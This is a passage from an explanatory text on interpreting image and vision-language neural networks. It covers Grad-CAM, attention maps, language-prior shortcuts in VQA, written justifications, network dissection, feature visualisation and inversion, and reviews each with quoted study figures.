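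The benchmark shows that a doctor should not treat the highlighted area as the location of the disease. A heatmap that matches the outline poorly may still be accurate, because the network may have used something outside the outline. The same applies to the boxes around objects in the husky case.

A good match can be just as hard to interpret, especially if the standard for a match is low. In 2025, *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* counted how often heatmaps touched particular lesions and landmarks in retinal photographs. The table shows how often this happened in 415 photographs with moderate retinopathy, of which the network graded 238 correctly and 177 incorrectly.

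| Region | Grad-CAM, correct grade | Grad-CAM, wrong grade | Integrated gradients, correct grade | Integrated gradients, wrong grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microaneurysms | 80% | 75% | 94% | 81% |
| Haemorrhages | 79% | 66% | 91% | 77% |
| Exudates | 87% | 83% | 96% | 88% |
| Optic disc | 96% | 95% | 98% | 100% |

The heatmaps touched lesions more often when the grade was correct, which is some evidence that the network used the lesions. But they touched the optic disc even more often, and every healthy retina has an optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Integrated gradients reached more of the lesions than Grad-CAM, but a map with scattered highlights will touch almost any part of the image. A stricter test would compare the share of total attribution that falls on lesions with the share of the image they cover.

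Researchers also still ask doctors to judge the heatmaps. For *Integration of ultra-widefield optical coherence tomography angiography images and clinical indicators*, two ophthalmologists reviewed all 189 early-stage retinopathy cases in two test groups and decided together whether the Grad-CAM highlights matched visible abnormalities. Such a review can catch a heatmap that highlights something medically absurd, but it is less useful when the heatmap covers both a lesion and much of the surrounding retina, because the network may have used either.

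## Captions and questions about images: explaining models that combine vision and language

A captioning model takes a photograph and produces a sentence about it. A visual question answering model takes a photograph and a question, such as "What color is the fire hydrant?", and produces a short answer. In the mid-2010s, researchers built both by joining a convolutional network to a language network, usually a long short-term memory (LSTM) network. An LSTM processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it as a list of numbers. In a captioning model, the LSTM receives the image features and the previous word, and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The model picks a word, feeds it back in, and repeats until it produces an end marker.

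*Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016) describes a typical question answering model. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a list of numbers, an LSTM does the same for the question, and the model combines the two lists and passes the result to a classifier. The classifier chooses among the most frequent answers in the training data, usually 1,000. Most researchers used the VQA collection of 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs. The typical model answered 54.13 per cent of the validation questions correctly and the winner of a 2016 contest answered 60.36 per cent, while people answer about 83 per cent correctly.

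Because each answer is a class with its own score, the methods from the earlier cases also apply to these models. But a model with two inputs can also fail by answering from the question and largely ignoring the photograph, which a heatmap over the photograph would not reveal.

### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

The medical studies used two kinds of coarse heatmap, class activation maps and Grad-CAM. Both start from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. At that depth a unit may respond to something as specific as a dog's face, and its feature map, often a 14-by-14 grid, still shows roughly where the face is.

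Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, removed the fully connected layers from several well-known networks and put global average pooling in their place. This step reduces each feature map to a single number, its average. The class score is then a weighted sum of these averages. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and $w_k^c$ the weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$. Zhou and colleagues leave out the division by the number of cells, which is the same for every map, so the score is

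$$S_c=\sum_k w_k^c\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}=\sum_{i,j}\underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c\,A^k_{ij}}_{M^c_{ij}}$$

The second form only changes the order of addition, to show that each cell contributes $M^c_{ij}$ to the score. The grid of these contributions is the class activation map, which becomes a heatmap when enlarged to the size of the photograph. Like relevance propagation, class activation mapping divides up the score itself, but it stops at the last convolutional layer instead of continuing to the pixels.

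The drawback is that the method only works on networks with this structure. Most networks need rebuilding and retraining first, which typically cost one or two percentage points of accuracy, and the structure does not suit captioning or question answering at all. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this restriction by replacing the weights with average gradients:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c\,A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

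$Z$ is the number of cells in a feature map. In a network like the one Zhou and colleagues built, the gradient at every cell of map $k$ is $w_k^c$, so $\alpha_k^c=w_k^c$ and the only remaining difference is the rectification.

Two small feature maps show the calculation. One has a 4 at the top left and a weight of 0.5, and the other has a 4 at the bottom right and a weight of −0.25:

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}-0.25\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}\;\xrightarrow{\ \mathrm{ReLU}\ }\;\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

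The cells of the class activation map add up to the class score, 2 − 1 = 1. Grad-CAM keeps only the 2 at the top left. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative cells to zero because they probably belong to other objects in the picture, and found that maps without this step located objects less well. However, this step also removes evidence against the class.

Averaging the gradients also loses information. If fully connected layers follow the feature maps, the gradient can differ from cell to cell. For example, if it is 1 at the top left of a map, −1 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere, the average is 0. Grad-CAM then gives the whole map a weight of 0, although the score depends on it.

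A 14 by 14 grid can show that the evidence for "tiger cat" lies on the cat, but it is too coarse to show that the evidence lies on the stripes. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore also multiplied the enlarged map, pixel by pixel, by the sharp picture from guided backpropagation, described at the start, and called the result Guided Grad-CAM. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation alone gave nearly identical pictures for "tiger cat" and "boxer", while Guided Grad-CAM showed only the animal that the label named.

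### Locating objects

Zhou and colleagues tested their maps on the ImageNet localisation task, where a network must name an object and draw a box around it. They kept the cells with values above 20 per cent of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected patch. The table shows the error on the 2014 test set with five guesses allowed.

| Method | Trained on object locations? | Error |
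|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | No | 46.4% |
| Class activation map, GoogLeNet | No | 42.9% |
| Same, with tuned choice of boxes | No | 37.1% |
| AlexNet | Yes | 34.2% |
| GoogLeNet | Yes | 26.7% |

Zhou and colleagues emphasised how close 37.1 is to 34.2, but they were comparing a newer network with an older one, and about six points of the improvement came from a box-selection rule they tuned on the validation set. The same kind of network trained on boxes did about ten points better. Class activation maps were still clearly better than gradient maps.

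Grad-CAM located objects about as accurately as class activation maps. On the VGG-16 network, its localization error was 56.51 per cent with one guess and 46.41 with five, compared with 57.20 and 45.14 for class activation maps. Its main advantage was that it did not require changing the network. Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild VGG-16 to produce class activation maps, and their version misclassified 33.4 per cent of photographs with one guess, compared with 30.4 per cent for the original.

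### What people could tell from the pictures

Selvaraju and colleagues also ran two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. In one, they took PASCAL VOC photographs with exactly two kinds of object, such as a cat and a dog, and made pictures showing the evidence for one of the two. They asked 43 workers which object each picture depicted. They tested four methods on 90 combinations of photograph and object, and collected nine answers for each picture. Workers chose correctly for 61.23 per cent of the Guided Grad-CAM pictures, 53.33 per cent of the deconvolution ones and 44.44 per cent of the guided backpropagation ones.

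Grad-CAM made a clear difference. But a worker guessing between two objects would be right half the time, so 61 per cent is a modest result, and guided backpropagation did not help with this task.

In the other study, 54 workers compared AlexNet with VGG-16, which is more accurate (a mean average precision of 79.09 on PASCAL VOC, against 69.20 for AlexNet). The study used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly. For each photograph, workers saw a visualization from each network and rated which network seemed more reliable, from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to +2 (clearly VGG-16). The average rating was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

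Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that the pictures help people trust the better network. The workers favoured it, but guided backpropagation produced most of this effect, even though it had failed to show which object it was explaining. The workers may have been responding to how clean the pictures looked. The study compared only one pair of networks, so it can't show whether workers would still favour the better network if the weaker one had cleaner pictures.

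Selvaraju and colleagues checked the faithfulness of the heatmaps by comparing them with occlusion results. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, against 0.168 for guided backpropagation. This supports the claim that Grad-CAM is more faithful than guided backpropagation, though all three correlations are weak.

Selvaraju and colleagues got a more useful result from a network that distinguished doctors from nurses. They trained it on 250 images of each from a search engine, and it classified 82 per cent of a more balanced test set correctly. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, with the same number of images per class, accuracy rose to 90 per cent. The heatmap suggested what to change in this case,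 but as with the copyright tag, the convincing evidence is the effect of the change.

Selvaraju and colleagues also altered a photograph of a cat and a dog imperceptibly, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" one of about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They count this as robustness, which is fair if the aim is to find the dog. But software usually rescales a heatmap before drawing it, so a person looking at this one could not tell that the network had given a dog almost no probability.

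### Heatmaps for captions and answers

Grad-CAM works with any differentiable score, and for captions Selvaraju and colleagues used the logarithm of the caption's probability. Their captioning model combined a VGG-16 network with an LSTM and was trained without information about where objects were in the images. For one caption, the map highlighted every kite and person in the photograph, although they were small. For another, it highlighted a pizza and a man but not the woman nearby, whom the caption did not mention.

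For question answering, the Grad-CAM paper computed maps for several answers to the same question. When the question was the colour of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap, the map for "red" highlighted the lower part, the map for "yellow" highlighted the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. These examples are persuasive, and they show that the image affects the scores. They don't show how much the image matters compared with the question, because Grad-CAM's map covers only the image.

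### Attention maps

Many question answering models already contained something that looked like an explanation. Instead of summarising the whole photograph at once, they gave each cell of the image grid a weight that depended on the question, and then took a weighted average:

$$a_i=\frac{\exp e_i}{\sum_j \exp e_j},\qquad v=\sum_i a_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the list of features for cell $i$, and the model calculates the number $e_i$ from those features and the question. The weights $a_i$ are positive and add up to 1. Researchers call this mechanism attention, and drawing the weights over the photograph gives an attention map.

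An attention map requires no extra computation and shows weights that the model used. However, it shows only how much of each cell went into the average, not what the later layers did with it. Suppose one cell has a weight of 0.8 and features that add nothing to the score of the chosen answer, and another has a weight of 0.2 and features that would add 10 points at full weight. The second cell then contributes all of the resulting 2 points, despite its lower weight. An attention map is also the same for every answer to a question, unlike the Grad-CAM maps of the fire hydrant. Researchers later argued at length about attention in text models, as the case on text classifiers describes.

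Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, compared attention maps with the regions that people use. They showed workers a blurred photograph with a question and its answer, and asked them to sharpen only as much as someone else would need to answer the question. Other people then answered from the partly sharpened photographs and were right 78.7 per cent of the time, almost as often as with the originals (80.0 per cent), so the sharpened regions contained what was needed. About 800 workers produced maps for nearly 60,000 questions.

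Das and colleagues reduced human and machine attention maps to 14 by 14 cells, ranked the cells and calculated the correlation between the rankings. They included two attention models and, for comparison, a program that predicts where people look in a photograph when they haven't been asked a question about it. Das and colleagues then repeated the comparison without the human maps that resembled a central blob, because people tend to look at the middle of a photograph and photographers tend to put things there.

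| Map compared with the human map | All maps | Without central maps |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention model | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Co-attention model, question level | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Prediction of free viewing | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person's map | 0.623 | |

A central blob, the same for every photograph and question, had a correlation of 0.458 with the human maps, higher than either model's. On the reduced set, the two attention models matched the human maps better than the free-viewing program did, which suggests that the models' maps depended on the question, but the correlations were tiny. Selvaraju and colleagues later made the same comparison using Grad-CAM on a model without attention and got a correlation of 0.136.

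Das and colleagues concluded that the models did not seem to use the same image regions as people. But the study did not test whether the models' attention maps accurately show which regions the models use. A low correlation between these maps and human attention could therefore mean either that the models use different regions from people or that the maps are inaccurate.

### Answering from the wording of the question

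Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, showed how much a model could get right without the photographs. In the VQA (visual question answering) dataset, "tennis" was the right answer to 41 per cent of questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39 per cent of those that began "How many". For questions that began "Do you see a", always answering "yes" was 87 per cent accurate, because the people who wrote the questions could see the photograph and rarely asked about things that weren't in it.

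Goyal and colleagues reduced this bias by pairing photographs that give different answers to the same question. For each question, workers saw 24 photographs similar to the original and picked one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. They could not do this for 22 per cent of the questions, such as those about the colour of a banana, which is yellow in most photographs. The resulting dataset, VQA 2.0, had about twice as many pairs of photograph and question as the original. The table shows accuracy on the old and new validation sets.

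| Model | Old set | New set | New set, after training on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.21% | 41.40% | 43.01% |
| Question and image, no attention | 54.40% | 47.56% | 51.62% |
| 2016 contest winner | 60.36% | 54.22% | 59.14% |

On the old set, adding the photograph to an otherwise similar model raised accuracy by only about six points. On the new set, the models that used photographs lost nearly as much accuracy as the one that never received any, as would be expected if they relied heavily on the wording of the questions. Training on the new data helped, but more than half of the winning model's recovery came from the new training set being twice as large as the old one. With a balanced training set of the old size, the model reached only 56.08 per cent.

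Agrawal and colleagues tested trained models by varying their inputs. When given only the first half of each question, the basic model gave the same answer as it did to the full question 40 per cent of the time. They then took 263 questions that people had asked about at least 25 photographs each. For 56 per cent of these questions, the basic model gave the same answer for at least half the photographs. The figure was 42 per cent for a model with attention and 40 per cent for the contest winner. Repeating an answer was often correct in this dataset. For example, people asked "What covers the ground?" only about photographs with snow on the ground.

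Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, used integrated gradients, the path method from the medical case, to find which words in a question affected a model's answer. They kept the photograph fixed and used an empty question as the baseline, so the attributions divided the change in the answer's probability among the words. Their model had an accuracy of 61.1 per cent. When asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", it correctly answered "very", but "symmetrical" had a low attribution. It also answered "very" when asked how spherical the bricks were or how fast they were speaking.

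Across many questions, the words with the highest attributions were mostly generic, such as "what", "how", "many" and "there", while nouns often had very low attributions. Mudrakarta and colleagues used this to write questions that would make the model answer incorrectly. Adding a prefix made of the generic words to a question should cause errors even though it adds no content, and prefixes made of other words should cause fewer.

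| Prefix | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1% |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
| "answer this for me" | 49.8% |
| "tell me" | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | 55.7% |

The model answered only 19 per cent of questions correctly with all three of the damaging prefixes. With the three milder ones it answered 46.9 per cent correctly, so any unfamiliar wording does some harm. The difference is still large, and it is good evidence for the attributions because Mudrakarta and colleagues used them to predict the model's behaviour on new questions. They also replaced the subject of each question with an irrelevant noun such as "tweet" or "childhood". The model gave the same answer to 75.6 per cent of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

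Mudrakarta and colleagues also concluded that the model relies largely on the image, which seems to contradict the other studies. They based this on its accuracy with an empty question, which was about 27 per cent, or 44.3 per cent of the original accuracy. But Goyal and colleagues found that answering "yes" to everything scores 27.38 per cent on the same validation questions, so an accuracy of 27 per cent is not evidence that the model used the image. For the same reason, it is less surprising that Mudrakarta and colleagues found the model keeps more than half its accuracy when every word except "color" is removed from the questions. The results fit together better if a few generic words determine the type of answer and the image helps the model choose among the common answers of that type.

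The problem persisted in VQA 2.0. *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019) reports that "2" was still the answer to 27 per cent of the "how many" questions in the VQA 2.0 training set. By 2021, models were approaching human accuracy on VQA 2.0. But when Sheng, Singh and colleagues asked people to write questions that a leading model would get wrong, a wide range of other strong models also did poorly on them (*Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, 2021).

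### Explanations in words

In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) adapted caption generation to explain the decisions of a classifier for 200 species of North American birds. An ordinary caption might describe a large bird with a white neck and a black back in the water, which fits both a western grebe and a Laysan albatross. A useful explanation for the grebe would mention its red eye.

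They gave the sentence generator the predicted species as well as the image features, and trained it with two aims. It had to reproduce sentences that people had written about the photographs, and its sentences had to allow a separate text classifier to identify the species. Training minimises

$$L_R-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w\sim p(w)}\big[R_D(\tilde w)\big],\qquad R_D(\tilde w)=p(C\mid\tilde w)$$

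where $L_R$ is the error in reproducing the human sentences, $\tilde w$ is a sentence sampled from the generator, $C$ is the correct species and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. Choosing a word is a discrete step with no gradient, so Hendricks and colleagues used a technique from reinforcement learning. It samples a sentence and makes it more probable in proportion to its reward $R_D$. The text classifier identified the species from human sentences only 22 per cent of the time, since many of them would fit several birds, but this was enough to make the generated sentences more specific than ordinary captions.

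Because the generator receives the species as input, it can learn that grebes have red eyes and mention a red eye that isn't visible in the photograph. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) addresses this by splitting each explanation into phrases, such as "red eye", and using a separate model to look for each one in the image.

The model in *Multimodal Explanations* (2018) gives a written reason for its answer and marks the image region that supports it. To create the training data, workers looked at a photograph, a question and an answer, then completed a sentence beginning with "because", as *Attentive Explanations* (2017) describes. Other people outlined the visual evidence. The data included about 30,000 sentences for question answering and 54,000 for photographs of activities.

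The explanations helped people judge whether the model was right. Their accuracy rose from 57.5 per cent without an explanation to 70.0 per cent with one for question answering, and from 51.5 to 80.5 per cent for activities. When the explanations came from a version of the model trained only on ordinary image descriptions, people's accuracy was 66.5 and 72.5 per cent. Most of the benefit for question answering therefore did not depend on training the model to give reasons. Perhaps people can tell that the model has misread a photograph when it describes the wrong thing.

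The main objection to all of these systems is that the text may justify an answer without reporting what caused it. The workers who wrote the "because" sentences explained why a person would give that answer, without knowing anything about the model's calculations. A model trained on their sentences could choose "tennis" because the question begins "What sport is", and then write that the player is holding a racket. The sentence would be true and the region correctly marked, even though the racket had not affected the choice. To test whether it had, one would have to remove the racket from the photograph and see whether the answer changes, not just check that it is there.

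Hendricks and colleagues distinguished introspection, which reports how a model reached its output, from justification, which explains why the output fits the visible evidence. They chose justification because it is more useful to non-experts. Later writers have not always kept the two apart. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024) says that having to explain an answer forces models to reveal their internal process and exposes those that use shortcuts, but nothing in the training of these systems ensures that their explanations do either. The same distinction applies to the reasons current vision-language models give with their answers.

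### Predicting what a model will answer

An explanation that helps someone understand a model should also help them predict what it will do. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 280 workers and a model with attention. Each worker saw 100 photographs, all with the same question, such as "Is it raining?" or "What room is this?". Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer out of 1,000 possibilities. The first 50 photographs were for practice and the last 50 were the test.

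Workers who were told after each practice photograph what the model had done predicted its failures about 13 percentage points more accurately than workers who weren't told, who scored 62.66 per cent. This feedback also raised accuracy at predicting the model's exact answers from 21.27 to 51.11 per cent. Always guessing the model's most common answer to the question would have scored 31.43 per cent, so the workers had learned more than which answers it gave most often. Some noticed that it couldn't count well, or that it gave the dominant colour of the photograph when asked about the colour of an object.

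Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried explaining the model with attention maps, Grad-CAM maps and a chart of its confidence in its top five answers (without the answers themselves). None of these explanations significantly improved either kind of prediction, with or without feedback. One worker commented that the model could have the right spot highlighted and still get the answer wrong.

The study covered only seven questions and spread 280 workers over two tasks and many conditions, so it could have missed a small benefit. It also didn't test written explanations, which the results in *Multimodal Explanations* suggest may work better for judging whether an answer is right. Still, the test was more demanding than asking which of two networks looks more reliable, and the heatmaps showed no clear benefit. In the husky study, explanations had helped graduate students spot a single flaw that was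 the same in every picture. A question answering model has many smaller flaws, and a heatmap of the image doesn't show those that come from the wording of the question.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also trained small neural networks to predict the model's failures. A network given the question and the image features was right 65 per cent of the time, and one given the question and the Grad-CAM map was right 73.14 per cent of the time. The comparison with people is unfair, because the networks learned from tens of thousands of examples while a worker had 50. But the results suggest that the heatmaps contained clues about when the model would fail, which people could not interpret.

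## Scene recognition: what individual units inside a network detect

A heatmap explains one prediction, but researchers also wanted to know what a network had learned in general. One way to find out is to look at what its individual units respond to across many images. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) did this for an AlexNet-type network that classified scenes into 205 kinds, such as bedrooms, bookstores and art galleries. The network's 2.4 million training photographs, from the MIT Places collection, were labelled by scene, but not by the objects in them. Many units in its later layers still responded to particular objects, such as lamps, buildings or people.

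Objects also seemed to matter for the network's decisions. Zhou and colleagues took photographs that the network classified correctly and removed one object at a time, always the one whose removal lowered the class score least, until the network got the scene wrong. In the bedroom photographs, the bed was still there at the end in 87 per cent of cases, the wall in 28 per cent and the window in 21 per cent.

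To find out what a unit responded to, researchers collected the photographs that activated it most. They then covered one small patch of each photograph at a time, at about 5,000 positions, and recorded how the activation changed. A unit in the last pooling layer can in principle receive information from a square 195 pixels wide, but the region that affected it averaged about 72 pixels wide.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then looked at the relevant regions of 60 images per unit, named the common theme and marked any images that did not fit. In each layer, about 60 per cent of the units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images. The themes were mostly colours and simple patterns in the early layers, and more often objects and scenes in the later ones. Among the 256 units of the last pooling layer, 15 responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each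 to a different type.

The number of units that detected an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how common the object was in a separate set of scene photographs, and 0.84 with the number of scene types for which it was the most informative clue. This suggests that the network learned to detect objects because they helped it tell scenes apart, not just because it saw them often. But 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects. A unit's 60 strongest responses also reveal little about what else activates it.

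### Network dissection

Asking people what every unit detects is too slow for large networks. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the task using images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. For most concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.

The method runs all the images through the network and records one unit's feature maps. It finds the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of the unit's activations exceed, enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, and marks the pixels above the threshold. It then measures how well these pixels match each concept:

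$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

$M_k(x)$ is the set of pixels that unit $k$ marks in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels labelled with concept $c$. IoU stands for intersection over union. If a unit marks 100 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 80, and 30 pixels are in both sets, then the union has 100 + 80 − 30 = 150 pixels and the IoU is 30/150 = 0.2.

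Bau and colleagues labeled each unit with its best-matching concept and called it a detector if the overlap was above 0.04. This is a lenient standard. The unit in the example passes easily, although it misses 50 of the 80 lamp pixels and marks 70 pixels that are not on a lamp. If the unit and the label each covered 100 pixels, eight shared pixels would be enough. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) questions whether such units should be called detectors.

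A much higher threshold would reject even accurate detectors of things that cover large areas, because each unit marks only about 0.5 per cent of all pixels. If sky covered 10 per cent of the pixels, a unit that marked nothing but sky would have an overlap of only 0.05. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

Human raters also checked the labels. For each unit, they saw 15 images with the unit's strongest regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. The table covers only units in a scene-trained AlexNet that people had been able to interpret.

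| Source of the phrase | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network dissection | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The automatic labels were fairly good in the last layer and poor in the first, where the available colours and textures described only a minority of the units well. The method can also mislabel a unit when the collection lacks the right concept. For example, it labelled one unit "crosswalk" that people had labelled "horizontal lines".

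### Detectors in different networks

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, compared networks by the number of different concepts that had at least one detector in the last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This ranking partly reflects layer size, since a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. VGG came first when they divided the count by the number of units. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet objects, probably because a scene contains many objects.

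The training task had a large effect on which detectors a network developed. Networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as putting shuffled pieces of a picture back in order, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its input contained no colour. A network trained to write captions had many object detectors.

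Object detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, or roughly one pass through the 2.4 million photographs. Further training could change what a unit detected. After Zhou and colleagues trained an ImageNet network further on scenes, 139 of its 256 units still detected the same concept, but one that had responded to white dogs became a waterfall detector. The old and new concepts often had similar colours or textures.

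More detectors did not always mean higher accuracy. Batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet, while accuracy rose from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent. Tripling the number of units in the last convolutional layer and simplifying the final stage gave the network many more detectors but about the same accuracy.

### Are single units special?

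Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random mixtures of units were as easy to interpret as the units themselves. If so, labelling a unit a "lamp unit" would explain little about how a network organises what it has learned, because almost any mixture would seem to mean something too.

Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the activations of a layer. For two units with activations $a$ and $b$, a rotation could produce

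$$r_1=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad r_2=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}$$

If $a$ responds only to lamps and $b$ only to beds, $r_1$ responds equally to both. The rotation loses no information, because $(r_1+r_2)/\sqrt2$ equals $a$ and $(r_1-r_2)/\sqrt2$ equals $b$. The next layer can therefore undo the rotation and produce the same output.

Randomly rotating all 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer reduced the number of concepts with a detector by 80 per cent, which made the units much harder to interpret individually. When Zhou and colleagues later retrained the layers above, accuracy was almost the same with the rotation (51.7 per cent) as without it (51.9 per cent).

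This is good evidence that single units are special, at least by this measure. One likely reason is that rectification acts on each unit separately, so the network does not treat all mixtures of units alike. But the result shows only that units are better directions to look at than random ones, not that they are the best. Some useful concepts may correspond to mixtures of units.

### Synthesising an image for a unit

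Labelled images can only reveal concepts that someone thought to label. Activation maximisation instead constructs an image that activates a unit strongly. It resembles a method from neuroscience, in which researchers look for the stimuli that make a brain cell fire most, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out. The objective is

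$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\big[a_k(x)-\lambda R(x)\big]$$

where $a_k(x)$ is the activation of unit $k$ for image $x$, $R$ is a penalty for unnatural images and $\lambda$ is its weight. The search usually starts from random noise. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the objective for each pixel, and the method changes the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats. For a convolutional unit, $a_k$ can be the activation at one position or the sum over the whole feature map. It can also be a class score, which gives a picture of the network's idea of a class.

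Without the penalty, the result is usually high-frequency noise that activates the unit strongly but doesn't look like anything recognisable. This seems to be partly because pooling and filters that move more than one pixel at a time create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe three main remedies, called regularisers, in *Feature Visualization* (2017).

One is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at each step, though this also suppresses real edges. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can grow. The strongest is to search only among images that another network can generate. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) describes this approach. If $G$ turns a list of numbers $z$ into an image,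 the search becomes

$$z^*=\arg\max_z\;\big[a_k(G(z))-\lambda\|z\|^2\big]$$

and the picture is $G(z^*)$. These pictures look the most realistic, but it is hard to tell which details come from the unit and which from the generator. If a unit responds only to a beak, for example, the generator may add the rest of the bird because beaks usually come with birds.

### What the synthesised images revealed

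In Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah and colleagues applied these techniques to GoogLeNet. The synthesised pictures progressed from edges in the early layers to textures, patterns and parts of objects in the later ones. Zeiler and Fergus had found a similar progression with deconvolution, but their method started from particular photographs.

A single synthesised picture can give a misleading idea of what a unit detects. For one unit, the picture seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with both eyes visible. Olah and colleagues then synthesised several pictures at once, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of these had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit supported this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour.

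Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) had made a similar point in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* about a class unit for "grocery store", which must respond to both rows of produce and shopfronts. They synthesised a separate picture for each type of image that activated the unit.

Other units had no coherent theme, such as one that responded to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Olah and colleagues concluded that neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network. They also found that random directions were often interpretable, though less often than single units. This agrees with the rotation experiment.

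*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* followed this work in 2018 and introduced semantic dictionaries, which pair each unit's activation for an image with a synthesised picture of what the unit responds to. The pairs are sorted by the size of the activation. A reader sees pictures of floppy ears or fur, for instance, instead of a list of numbers. The pictures can also represent things that have no convenient name, but the reader still has to interpret them.

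### How far to trust the pictures

Olah and colleagues wrote in 2018 that feature visualisation "helps us answer what the network detects". *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) quotes this and similar claims and disputes how reliable the pictures are. The main difficulty is that synthesised images do not look like photographs, so a network may process the two differently. A network can even be modified so that its synthesised pictures show an arbitrary pattern while its behaviour on photographs stays the same. Slack and colleagues fooled LIME and SHAP by exploiting the same kind of difference between artificial and real inputs.

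The pictures can be unhelpful even when nobody has tampered with the network. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) say in *VITAL* that current methods often produce unrecognisable images with repeated patterns and artefacts. They try to correct this by matching the synthesised image's statistics to those of real images. This may make the pictures easier to read, but, like an image generator, it adds information from outside the unit. A sensible check is to use the picture to predict which new photographs will activate the unit and then measure the activations, much as Olah and colleagues did with the dog fur.

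### Reconstructing an image from its features

Feature inversion asks how much of a photograph survives in a layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, look for an image that produces nearly the same activations as the original:

$$x^*=\arg\min_x\;\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x_0)\|^2+\lambda R(x)$$

Here $\Phi(x_0)$ is all of a layer's activations for the original image $x_0$, and $R$ again penalises unnatural images. If two photographs differ only in something the layer ignores, both fit $\Phi(x_0)$ equally well, so errors in the reconstruction may show which information the layer has lost. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that several layers kept photographically accurate information about the image.

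Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to turn activations back into images. It could recover the colours and rough outlines of a photograph from the higher layers, and even from the class probabilities alone. This is surprising, since the probabilities are meant to identify only what is in the picture. Part of the result comes from what the second network learned about typical photographs, such as that an image with a high probability for "banana" is likely to contain yellow.

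Inversion shows what information a layer contains, but not whether later layers use it. A network may preserve the colour of a wall even if the colour doesn't affect whether it classifies the scene as a bedroom or a bookstore.

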